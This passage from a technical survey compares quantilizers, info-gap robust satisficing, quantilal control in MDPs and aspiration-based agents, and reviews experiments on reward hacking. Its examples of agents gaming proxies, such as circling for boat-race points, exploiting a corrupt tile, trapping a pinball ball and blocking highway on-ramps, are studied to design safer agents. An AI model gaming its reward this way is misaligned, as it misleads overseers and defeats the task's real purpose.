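Dividing by t shows that no rule can tolerate a k larger than the sum on the right. That sum is the average amount by which human trades exceed the requirement, counting trades below it as zero. A quantilizer that collects exactly the actions scoring above r reaches this limit. For r = 7, these actions are C, D and E, and the sum is 0.15 × 1 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × 13 = 0.4. For r = 4.3, B also qualifies, and the sum is 1.15.

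The required value r determines q, the share of human trades that score above r. An agent can therefore follow the rule as a satisficer that draws its options from the base distribution and uses r as its standard. The firm's requirement applies to the average true value of the agent's choices, but the agent applies r to the proxy utility of each option.

With info-gap theory, the designers don't have to supply k. Under maximin, they supplied a budget of 0.3 and got q = 0.2 and a guaranteed value of 7.5. They can instead supply a required value of 7.5 and get q = 0.2 and a tolerated budget of 0.3.

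The designers can't learn this way whether 0.4 is enough. If the average hidden harm is really 3, the agent may miss the required value by a long way, so they still need some idea of how large k could be. But judging whether the average hidden harm of human trading is below 0.4 is easier than estimating it, and a reviewer may be able to do the first without the second.

With a high requirement, robust satisficing chooses as a maximizer would, just as a satisficer does with a high standard. If the firm requires 15, the best rule tolerates a k of only 0.05. The method doesn't make an agent mild, but designers can use it to see how little error a high requirement allows. They could then lower the requirement, much as Simon's chooser lowers an aspiration level that proves too hard to meet.

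The results depend on measuring error with the base distribution. If every strategy's hidden cost had the same cap, the maximizer would be the most robust rule, just as it was the best rule under maximin. Users of info-gap theory choose the shape of the uncertainty sets themselves, and nothing in the theory would have led them to weight the costs by what people usually do.

The example also shows why higher robustness need not mean a higher chance of success. If all the hidden cost falls on C, a maximizer still gets 20, however large the cost. The 0.2-quantilizer drops below 7 once the average cost passes 0.4, even though its robustness is three times the maximizer's.

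### What happens after a miss

Ben-Haim's robustness function measures how much error an option can take before it fails, but not how badly it fails afterward. A DRO planner who requires a target inside a fixed radius has the same blind spot beyond it. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, allow the option to miss its target under any distribution, provided that the miss is in proportion to the distance from past data:

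minimize κ such that (expected loss under P) − τ ≤ κ × distance(P, P̂) for every P

Here τ is the acceptable loss, P̂ is the distribution of past observations, and κ is the fragility. A smaller κ means that results worsen more slowly as the true distribution departs from P̂. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds for this method and for a rival one, and the bounds show what a planner gives up for lower sensitivity to such departures.

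In the trading example, k can serve as the distance. Each extra unit of k lowers a rule's worst-case value by the rule's highest probability ratio, so that ratio is the fragility. The best rule then has the lowest ratio among those whose expected proxy utility reaches the target. For a target of 7, that is a 0.4-quantilizer, which has an expected proxy utility of exactly 7 and a ratio of 2.5.

This answer differs from Ben-Haim's for the same target. At k = 0.3, the 0.4-quantilizer guarantees 6.25, below the target of 7, while the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 7.5. Both guarantee 5 at k = 0.8. At k = 3, the 0.4-quantilizer guarantees −0.5 and the 0.2-quantilizer −6. Ben-Haim's approach is better for designers who would be ruined by falling short of 7. If they can tolerate a small shortfall and mainly fear a k far larger than anyone expects, minimizing fragility serves them better.

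Long and colleagues tried their method on two problems, choosing a portfolio and distributing stock across a network. They report that its solutions improved results on new data more effectively, by a variety of measures, and so reduced the optimizer's curse.

The portfolio model in *Robust Satisficing* closely resembles a quantilizer. The investor minimizes the largest share held in any one asset, subject to a target for the average return and a limit on conditional value at risk. If every asset has the same base probability, the largest share is proportional to the highest probability ratio. Without the risk limit, the best portfolio would therefore be a quantilizer's distribution over assets, with a uniform base distribution. The paper came out years after Taylor's, and its solution has the same form, although the motivation was a concern about unreliable market data.

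Both versions protect only an average. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also starts from an acceptable target but tries to control how far actual results violate it.

### Is info-gap theory maximin in other terms?

Moshe Sniedovich, the mathematician who wrote the maximin tutorial, has argued for years that info-gap theory is not new. In the abstract of *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he calls the theory's robustness model a simple instance of Wald's maximin and equates it with the radius of stability, a measure of how far a system can move from a given point in any direction and still meet its conditions. Mathematicians were using that measure by the early 1960s.

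*When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, one of Sniedovich's web pages, shows the two models side by side in symbols. To translate one into the other, let the chooser announce an option and a horizon α, and let an adversary pick any possibility within that horizon. The chooser scores α if the option still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. In the trading example with a required value of 7, announcing the 0.2-quantilizer with a horizon of 0.4 scores 0.4. Announcing it with a horizon of 0.5 scores 0, because the adversary can push its value down to 6.5. The highest score the chooser can guarantee is the robustness of the most robust option, so maximizing robustness is a maximin problem.

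In his paper with Schwartz and Dacso, Ben-Haim answered that minimax, which is maximin stated in terms of losses, is "a kind of cousin" of robust satisficing but differs from it in two ways. First, minimax gives no help when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome could be. Second, minimax insures against the worst case, whereas robust satisficing aims for a good enough result under as many conditions as possible.

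This argument has some merit. If k has no upper limit, every rule for the trading agent has an unlimited worst case, so maximin over the hidden costs can't rank the rules, but the robustness function can. This doesn't answer the formal objection, though, because in the translated game the chooser names the horizon and nobody has to limit k beforehand. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich answers the paper by calling maximin the theory's "Grandmother" and listing precedents from about 1940, about 1960 and 1972. Those dates fit Wald's rule, the radius of stability and the criterion of Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta.

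In another reply, Ben-Haim distinguished between "observational" and "behavioral" comparisons of the two methods. He seems to mean that two people can make the same choice from different information and with different goals. Sniedovich dismissed the distinction as a diversion from a simple mathematical question.

Sniedovich's other main complaint is that the analysis is local, because it works outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure. An option that fails for errors between 2 and 3 but works for all others up to 100 has a robustness of only 2. An option that works for errors up to 5 and fails for all larger ones has a robustness of 5, so it ranks higher under info-gap theory. Sniedovich concludes that the theory is thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be far from the truth. The objection has some force for the trading agent, because its designers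 start from an estimate of no hidden cost, which they already believe is false.

Maximin lets its user choose the payoffs and the adversary's options freely, so many rules are instances of it, and info-gap's being one proves less about its novelty than it may seem to. Robust optimization can also be expressed as satisficing. Jaillet, Jena and colleagues (2022) present a general satisficing model that has robust optimization as a special case, and *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that classical robust problems can be rewritten as a search for the largest uncertainty set that still meets a target.

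Sniedovich offers a better test in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*. He argues that since any satisficing problem can be posed as an optimization problem, what matters is which quantity a method optimizes and which it satisfices. By this test, info-gap theory differs from maximin with a fixed budget, which optimizes the guaranteed value, whereas info-gap theory satisfices that value and optimizes the budget. The radius of stability is a much more damaging precedent because it was developed some forty years before Ben-Haim's book to answer the same question from the same inputs.

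A similar overlap in operations research caused less controversy. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) notes that with only one data sample, Long and colleagues' model is a special case of a model that Ben-Tal and others published in 2017.

The two sides of the info-gap dispute used different criteria for whether a model is new. Sniedovich held that a model that reduces to an older one is not new, and that its author should at least have known about the older one. In *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, Sniedovich (2008) finds it puzzling that both editions of Ben-Haim's book overlook maximin and robust optimization. Ben-Haim distinguished models by the question a chooser asks and the information the chooser has when asking it.

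By the formal standard, the quantilizer is no longer new once someone writes it as a robust linear program with a budget of 1. By Ben-Haim's standard, to count as a precedent, an earlier rule would also have to start with a trusted distribution over actions and a score that may omit something important. The radius of stability has neither. Ortega and Lee's agent has a trusted distribution and an adversary, but they assumed that the score was right.

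## Decisions made in sequence

All the comparisons so far concern a single choice, but a trading agent makes thousands. MIRI warned that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because probability ratios multiply. A 0.2-quantilizer picks strategy E five times as often as human traders do, so it is 25 times as likely as they are to pick E twice in a row, and almost ten million times as likely to pick it ten times in a row.

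### Quantilizing a pair or quantilizing twice

Taylor illustrated the problem with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution makes every number equally likely. The agent can apply a q of 12.5% to the pair of numbers or to each number separately.

A quantilizer over pairs samples evenly from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are the top eighth of possible pairs. The single-choice bound then limits its expected hidden cost to 8 times that of the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1, and these pairs make up only 1/64 of the possibilities. If all the hidden cost lies in these pairs, this agent incurs 64 times the base cost. The quantilizer over pairs chooses one of them one time in eight, so it incurs 8 times the base cost.

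Quantilizing separately earns more on average, 1.875 compared with about 1.67. But if the designers accept a factor of 64, the agent can earn slightly more, about 1.88, by quantilizing the pair with q = 1/64. The difference is larger for two trades in the five-strategy example.

| Rule for two trades | Expected total score | Highest probability ratio for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate both times | 8.6 | 1 |
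| Quantilize the pair with q = 0.2 | 14.9 | 5 |
| Quantilize each trade with q = 0.2 | 18 | 25 |
| Quantilize the pair with q = 0.04 | 20.9 | 25 |

Designers could keep the factor at 5 by quantilizing whole sequences of trades, but the agent could then improve only a little on people when the sequences are long. Over 100 trades, good and bad choices mostly average out, so the best fifth of human sequences score about 4.7 per trade, compared with 4.3 for all human sequences. Over 10,000 trades, the best fifth score about 4.34.

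Separate choices are safe if hidden costs add up, so that the cost of a pair of trades is the sum of their separate costs. Each trade by a 0.2-quantilizer then has an expected cost of at most 5 times the human average, and the total is at most 5 times the human total, however many trades the agent makes. With a budget of 0.3 per trade, ten trades score 90 and lose at most 15, which leaves a guaranteed value of 75. The assumption fails when the harm comes from the combination of choices, because each choice can be ordinary even though people would almost never make all of them together.

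Taylor thought that separate quantilization is usually not dangerous, and asked whether a weaker assumption about costs would justify it. For independent trades, one possible assumption is that each part of the hidden cost depends on at most m consecutive choices. The agent produces any given run of m choices at most (1/q)ᵐ times as often as people do. A 0.2-quantilizer's total cost is then at most 25 times the human total when m is 2 and 125 times when m is 3, however long it trades. To use this bound, designers would have to know how far apart two choices can be and still do harm together.

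### Quantilizing an updated base distribution

The bound also weakens if designers update the base distribution. Suppose a firm trains a model of its human traders, runs a 0.2-quantilizer on it for a year, then retrains the model on the agent's own trades and quantilizes again. The top 20% of the top 20% is the top 4%, so after n rounds the agent is a 0.2ⁿ-quantilizer relative to the original model.

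| Round | Chance of picking C / D / E (%) | Expected proxy utility | Limit on the probability ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 / 75 / 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 20 | 125 | −10 |

By the third round the agent is a maximizer, because always picking E requires a ratio of only 100 and the limit is now 125. This happens even though q stays the same and the agent stays within five times its current base distribution in each round.

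Mixing in fresh human data can stop this growth. If the agent's trades make up a tenth of the data each year and people supply the rest, the limit on the ratio rises from 5 to 7 to 8 and never exceeds 9. The limit levels off only if the agent's share of the data is smaller than q, which is 20% here.

In operations research, the cross-entropy method deliberately repeats top-fraction selection. It scores a sample of proposed solutions, shifts the distribution toward the highest-scoring percentage, and samples again. Someone who trusts the score wants the distribution to close in on the best solutions. The method predates Taylor's proposal, so selecting from the top fraction of a distribution was not new. But the cross-entropy method uses its starting distribution only to begin the search, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee depends on keeping that distribution.

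In *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show a further problem: when scores are noisy, this kind of selection optimizes a quantile instead of the expected value. Suppose half the proposals always earn 10, and the other half are gambles that earn 20 with a 30% chance and otherwise nothing, for an average of 6. Winning gambles make up 15% of the sample, so they fill three quarters of the top 20%. In the next round, they make up 22.5% of the sample and fill the whole top 20%, so the method settles on the gamble despite its lower average. The paper offers a variant that corrects this. A quantilizer avoids the problem if it ranks actions by expected proxy utility, but not if it ranks them by how well they happened to turn out.

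Some researchers hope to use repeated quantilization to exceed human ability gradually. An AI helping someone play chess could look for a short series of moves leading to a position that the player would rate as good but would need luck to reach. Repeating this throughout the game should produce much better play than the player's own. A critic objected that the safety bound gets worse with each repetition, and that people misjudge many of the best moves in chess. The reply was that each short plan aims only at the player's rating of the position at its end, not at a distant goal of the AI's. That removes one reason for the AI to steer toward a harmful outcome over many steps, but the probability ratios still multiply with each repetition.

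### Quantilal control

AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy extended the quantilizer to Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Kosoy's version has finitely many states and actions. Each state has a known reward, and the agent's score is a weighted average of the rewards of the states it visits. The hidden cost has the same form, with an unknown, nonnegative penalty in place of each state's reward. Under the base policy, the penalty averages at most k.

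Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it does best against the worst penalty that this budget allows. Such a policy maximizes

guaranteed value = (expected reward) − k × (highest visit ratio)

The visit ratio is how often the agent visits a state divided by how often the base policy does, with time weighted as in the score. The agent can therefore freely choose an unusual action if it leads to states that people often reach anyway.

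For example, a trader decides each morning whether to work in the domestic or the foreign market. In the foreign market, the trader then chooses between bonds and options. People choose the foreign market on 20% of days and options on 20% of those days, so they end 4% of days with options. The reward depends only on the final state and is 4 for the domestic market, 8 for bonds and 12 for options. The cost budget is 0.3.

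| Policy | Ends in domestic / bonds / options (%) | Expected reward | Highest visit ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 80 / 16 / 4 | 4.96 | 1 | 4.66 |
| Quantilal policy | 0 / 80 / 20 | 8.8 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 0.2-quantilizer at each decision | 0 / 0 / 100 | 12 | 25 | 4.5 |

The quantilal policy always goes to the foreign market and then imitates people, so it uses its whole allowance of unusual behavior in the morning. The agent that quantilizes each decision separately uses the same allowance twice.

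In this example the quantilal policy is also an ordinary 0.2-quantilizer over final states, because the trader can bring about any mixture of them. When chance partly determines the final state, the agent cannot bring about some mixtures, and the best policy then has no simple description as a sample from the top fraction.

The best action can also depend on where the agent started, which doesn't happen in an ordinary MDP. When the day starts in the foreign market, people reach options 20% of the time. The budget of 0.3 then allows a penalty of only 1.5 on options instead of 7.5, and always choosing options guarantees 10.5. So a trader who starts in the foreign market should always choose options, while a trader who chose to go there should imitate what people do there.

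Kosoy proved that some quantilal policy is always Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the time. If the weights on future rewards shrink by a constant factor at each step, some quantilal policy is also stationary, meaning that it depends only on the state. Unlike the best policy in an ordinary MDP, it may have to randomize. If the base policy is stationary, the guaranteed value approaches a limit as the agent becomes more patient.

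Kosoy first gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates a quantilal policy as closely as desired. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* finds one exactly by solving a single linear program. Its variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints keep these frequencies consistent with the MDP's transition probabilities, require the guaranteed value to hold wherever the adversary concentrates the penalty, and exclude states that the base policy never reaches. Quantilizing in an MDP is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in one.

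These results still assume that hidden costs add up over the states. Designers can account for interactions between choices by making each state record more of the past, but this greatly increases the number of states. They must also know the transition probabilities and how often the base policy visits each state. Kosoy planned to extend the method to environments that the agent has to learn.

Kosoy's problem belongs to a broader class in which the rewards are uncertain but the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that for any closed and bounded set of possible rewards, some stationary policy is as good as any policy that uses the agent's history. When the set has flat faces, as Kosoy's does, a linear program can find the best policy. Both results hold because the expected total is a sum of rewards weighted by visit frequencies.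 The agent chooses the weights and the adversary chooses the rewards, much as in the single-choice problem.

Grand-Clément shows that when the set of rewards is also convex, an agent can't raise its worst-case value by learning about hidden costs as it incurs them, even if it sees every reward it receives. The standard theory thus covers much of quantilal control, apart from the choice of a budget weighted by what a trusted policy does.

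### Rectangularity

Operations researchers studied a different uncertainty in MDPs more than a decade before Taylor's paper, asking what an agent should do when the transition probabilities might be wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, which people often estimate poorly.

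Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives each state and action a set of possible distributions over the next state. An adversary sees the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution from each set. The agent can find its best policy by working backward from the end with a robust form of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs:

value of a state = the maximum over actions of the minimum over distributions of (expected reward + expected value of the next state)

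This recursion is valid because of rectangularity, a condition that Iyengar (2005, *Mathematics of Operations Research*) took from the economists Epstein and Schneider. It requires that the adversary's choice for one state and action never limits its choices elsewhere. If this condition holds and the problem has finitely many steps and actions, some deterministic Markov policy is optimal.

Suppose a market rises with some fixed probability between 40% and 60%. A firm bets 10 at even odds on a rise on Monday and 10 on a fall on Tuesday. The two bets have a combined expected value of 0 whatever the probability is, because any change in it raises the value of one bet as much as it lowers the value of the other. A rectangular adversary may use 40% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, so the firm's worst-case expected value is −4. Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity is not always appropriate and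 is most troublesome when a problem has no final step. Its effects are less serious if the agent may use only stationary policies.

Rectangularity makes the problem much easier to solve. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) defined the sets by limiting KL divergence and found that robustness added practically no computation. For general sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policies may have to be randomized and depend on the agent's history. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits these results to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013 and gives them as the reason so much research has assumed rectangularity.

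Rectangularity and Taylor's additive costs are both independence assumptions that let an agent solve a long problem one step at a time. An agent that wrongly assumes additive costs overlooks some harms and loses its guarantee, but wrongly assuming rectangularity merely makes it too cautious, because it guards against combinations that can't occur, as the firm with two bets does.

Applied to hidden costs, rectangularity would give every state its own budget, and the robust Bellman equation would then give a separate quantilizer in each state. In the example with bonds and options, an agent that uses these quantilizers ends every day with options and calculates a guaranteed value of 9, after subtracting 1.5 for each of its two decisions. The calculation is correct only if people's average hidden cost is at most 0.3 in each situation, including the rare days when they work in the foreign market.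 Kosoy's budget limits only the average over all days, and under that weaker assumption the same policy guarantees 4.5.

The original robust MDPs offer no protection against a flawed score, because Iyengar treats the reward for each transition as certain.

### Aspirations that move from step to step

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, applies Simon's idea of an aspiration level to sequences of decisions. Its members want to build AI agents that don't maximize any function of the state of the world. A satisficer may still choose the policy with the highest total over the sequence, but a SatisfIA agent tries to make the expected total equal a target or fall within an interval.

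*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* demonstrates the method with an agent that wants an average of 2.5 apples. The agent can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport, which gets it there two-thirds of the time and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve after each action. Staying at home gives 0, walking gives 3 to 6, and public transport gives 2 to 4. It then picks one action that can give a total at or below the target and one that can give a total at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the expected total equals the target. If the two actions are staying at home and walking, it walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays at home, for an average of 2.5.

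If the agent picks public transport, it doesn't need to mix at home, because its target of 2.5 already lies within the range of 2 to 4, a quarter of the way up. If it reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, it sets its new target a quarter of the way up that range, at 3.75, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If it fails to reach the market, its new target is 0. The average target over both outcomes is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

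*Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* (Heitzig, 2024) extends the method to intervals. If the agent wants between 2 and 3 apples and takes public transport, its interval covers the lower half of the range. At the market that half runs from 3 to 4.5, so the agent aims for the middle, 3.75, and again averages 2.5 apples. An interval gives the agent more freedom than a single number because the agent doesn't have to find a policy with one exact result.

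The agent is certain to meet its aspiration if its model of the world is correct and the aspiration is feasible at the start. The proof works backward from the last step. Mixing two actions preserves the average at each decision, and rescaling the target preserves it when the next state is random.

This guarantee covers only the average. Suppose an agent may buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. If it tosses a coin each day, it gets exactly one apple only half the time. Similarly, an agent that must restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA researchers therefore want the agent to choose moderate candidate actions.

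The choice of candidates also affects hidden cost. In the trading example, all four agents in the next table have an expected proxy utility of exactly 9, so they all meet an aspiration of 9.

| How the agent reaches 9 | Highest probability ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | 5 | 7.5 |
| C and D, half the time each | 12.5 | 5.25 |
| One candidate below 9 and one above, drawn from human trades | 15.8 | 4.2 |
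| A 61% of the time and E 39% | 38.9 | −2.7 |

Drawing both candidates from human trades avoids the worst result, but the agent still picks D 63% of the time, because D is the most common strategy that scores above 9. The agent's guaranteed value is hardly better than imitation's. An aspiration for the score doesn't limit how far the agent's choices depart from the base distribution, so designers have to add that limit separately.

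Heitzig's project has tried several rules for keeping actions moderate. In one toy problem, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule against aspirations near the edge of the feasible range makes it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A rule against large daily changes makes it do nothing for four days and then harvest six a day at the end. Both rules look only one step ahead, and neither prevents extreme actions. The project is exploring rules that look further ahead, and it recommends keeping some randomness in the final choice in case the rules don't cover something.

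*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) allows aspirations for several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The paper's algorithm again guarantees that the expected totals fall within the chosen set, and the computation needed at the start of a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. Designers can also use the algorithm to limit the probability of undesirable events they list in advance.

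An agent that requires only a minimum of a single quantity begins as a satisficer. Its aspiration interval may shrink as it moves from state to state, so it can avoid maximization in more situations than a satisficer would. Dima and colleagues say that a different way of passing on aspirations would produce quantilization, by which they mean giving some probability to every feasible expected total above a threshold. Their description omits the cap on the probability ratio, which Taylor's guarantee requires.

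They do suggest keeping the agent close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people. This would bring back a trusted distribution, but they propose measuring closeness by KL divergence, which still lets an agent pick a rare action far more often than people do. They also treat closeness as one heuristic among several and don't derive a bound on hidden cost from it.

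## Tests on trained agents and language models

Kosoy's algorithm and the aspiration-based agents assume that someone knows what each action will lead to. A trained agent has to learn this from experience, and it usually has only samples of what people do, not the exact frequency of each action. It can only approximate a quantilizer, so the guarantee may not hold for the approximation. Researchers tested quantilizers in 2017 and 2019. Later experiments tested related rules that also limit how far an agent departs from a base policy.

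### A gridworld with one corrupt tile

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper also describes a real agent, trained on a boat-racing game, that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race.

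Without some limit on the errors, no agent is guaranteed to do well. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues measure regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which rewards are true. They prove that when the errors are unlimited, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

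They therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. On a scale from 0 to 1, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it. The agent is therefore also a satisficer, and its base distribution is uniform over states.

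At least a share 1 − δ of the states meet the standard, and at most m of those are corrupt, so the average true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − m / ((1 − δ) × N))

The best standard is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees a true reward of (1 − √(m/N))² per step. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent gets at least about 0.94 per step. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption.

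A uniform base distribution works here because good states are common, though it worked badly for the coffee-making robot. The result also depends on whether the distribution is uniform over states or over actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and hundreds of others lead to a corrupt one that looks slightly better. An agent that adds randomness to its choice of action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas the quantilizing agent, which chooses among states, picks each one half the time.

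Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best, and with a softmax version that randomizes more. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward.

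| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, five of the 25 tiles meet the standard, so the quantilizing agent is a 0.2-quantilizer. It should choose a goal tile four times in five, for an average of 0.72. The average should be 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.45 with one. The agent with δ = 0.2 came close to all three averages.

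All three standards admit the same tiles, so the other two agents should have done equally well. With a single goal tile, however, they averaged only 0.13 and 0.05. The rule can't account for this difference, so it must come from how the agents learned.

Results also varied widely between runs, because each run depended on one random choice. With two goal tiles, even an exact quantilizer would spend a third of its runs entirely on the corrupt tile.

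In most tasks an agent can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies wouldn't help if most of them get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that samples a rewarding state and then follows a policy associated with it. The policies get their rewards from separate sets of states. Like Kosoy's method, this takes into account the states an agent visits. But it requires estimating the value of every policy, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

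They also speculate that in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning, a quantilizer would probably have to give up about 20% of the score to choose from a wide range of winning strategies. They credit quantilization to Taylor and defend its randomness by analogy with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the input first protects it from anyone who deliberately supplies those inputs. They don't cite the work on robust MDPs, although their agent also faces a worst-case reward.

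### Imitating the best human games

Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three games. In each game a maximizer can raise the proxy without doing what the designer wants.

| Game | Proxy | Designer's aim | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned over and fell |
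| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the human games on the proxy and training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. The human data consisted of 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. The baselines were a network trained to imitate all the games and an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

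The quantilizers got a higher true score than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also beat imitation by a wide margin, but quantilizers with a larger q scored hardly any better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximizer baselines but mostly not for imitation.

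The result in Video Pinball is the most surprising, because Taylor's theorem should apply there. It is the only game of the three in which hidden benefits are impossible, since the true score is the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

The poor result is probably due partly to a shortage of data. The top 1% of the recordings is 38 games of Hopper, but only nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball. A smaller q improves the examples but leaves the network fewer to learn from. In theory, a quantilizer has access to the whole base distribution, so it doesn't face this trade-off.

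Training also weakens the cap on the probability ratio. Choosing from the top fraction q of whole games makes each game at most 1/q times as likely as before. But a network that imitates single moves can combine moves from different games into a game that no human would play. In Hopper, the agent also used the average of the movements the network predicted, instead of sampling one. If half the players bend a joint forward and half bend it back, the average is to hold it still, which none of them did. Carey says the trained agents only approximate a quantilizer and may do worse than its guarantee.

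Although Carey stated the problem as a maximin, the paper cites nothing from robust optimization.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues assume a correlation of r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre agent is therefore not reward hacking as long as it does no worse than the base policy the designers already had.

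They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the agent and the base policy visit each combination of state and action.

In the trading example with r = 0.7, the 0.2-quantilizer has a proxy gain of 1.60 and a χ² of 4, so its true gain is at least (1.60 − 1.43)/0.7, or about 0.25. The maximizer has a much larger proxy gain of 5.35, but its χ² is 99, so the bound rules out only losses greater than 2.5 standard deviations.

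Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². In theory, the multiple is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the penalty is larger when the correlation r is weaker. If training raises the bound above zero, the true reward must have improved, but training isn't guaranteed to raise it that far.

The usual penalty in RLHF differs from the one Laidlaw and colleagues propose in two ways. First, it compares the trained and base policies' choices in each situation, but not how often each policy reaches that situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step receives almost no penalty, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on choices alone fails to guarantee an improvement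 over many steps. Second, the usual penalty is a KL divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios less than their χ² divergence does.

They tested both changes in five simulated environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed. The maximizer's cars blocked highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.
- In pandemic control, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost.
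- In the diabetes simulation, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin.
- For a chat model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the truth.
- In a gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands. For the chat model, a penalty on choices and a penalty on visits are the same.

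| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chat model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
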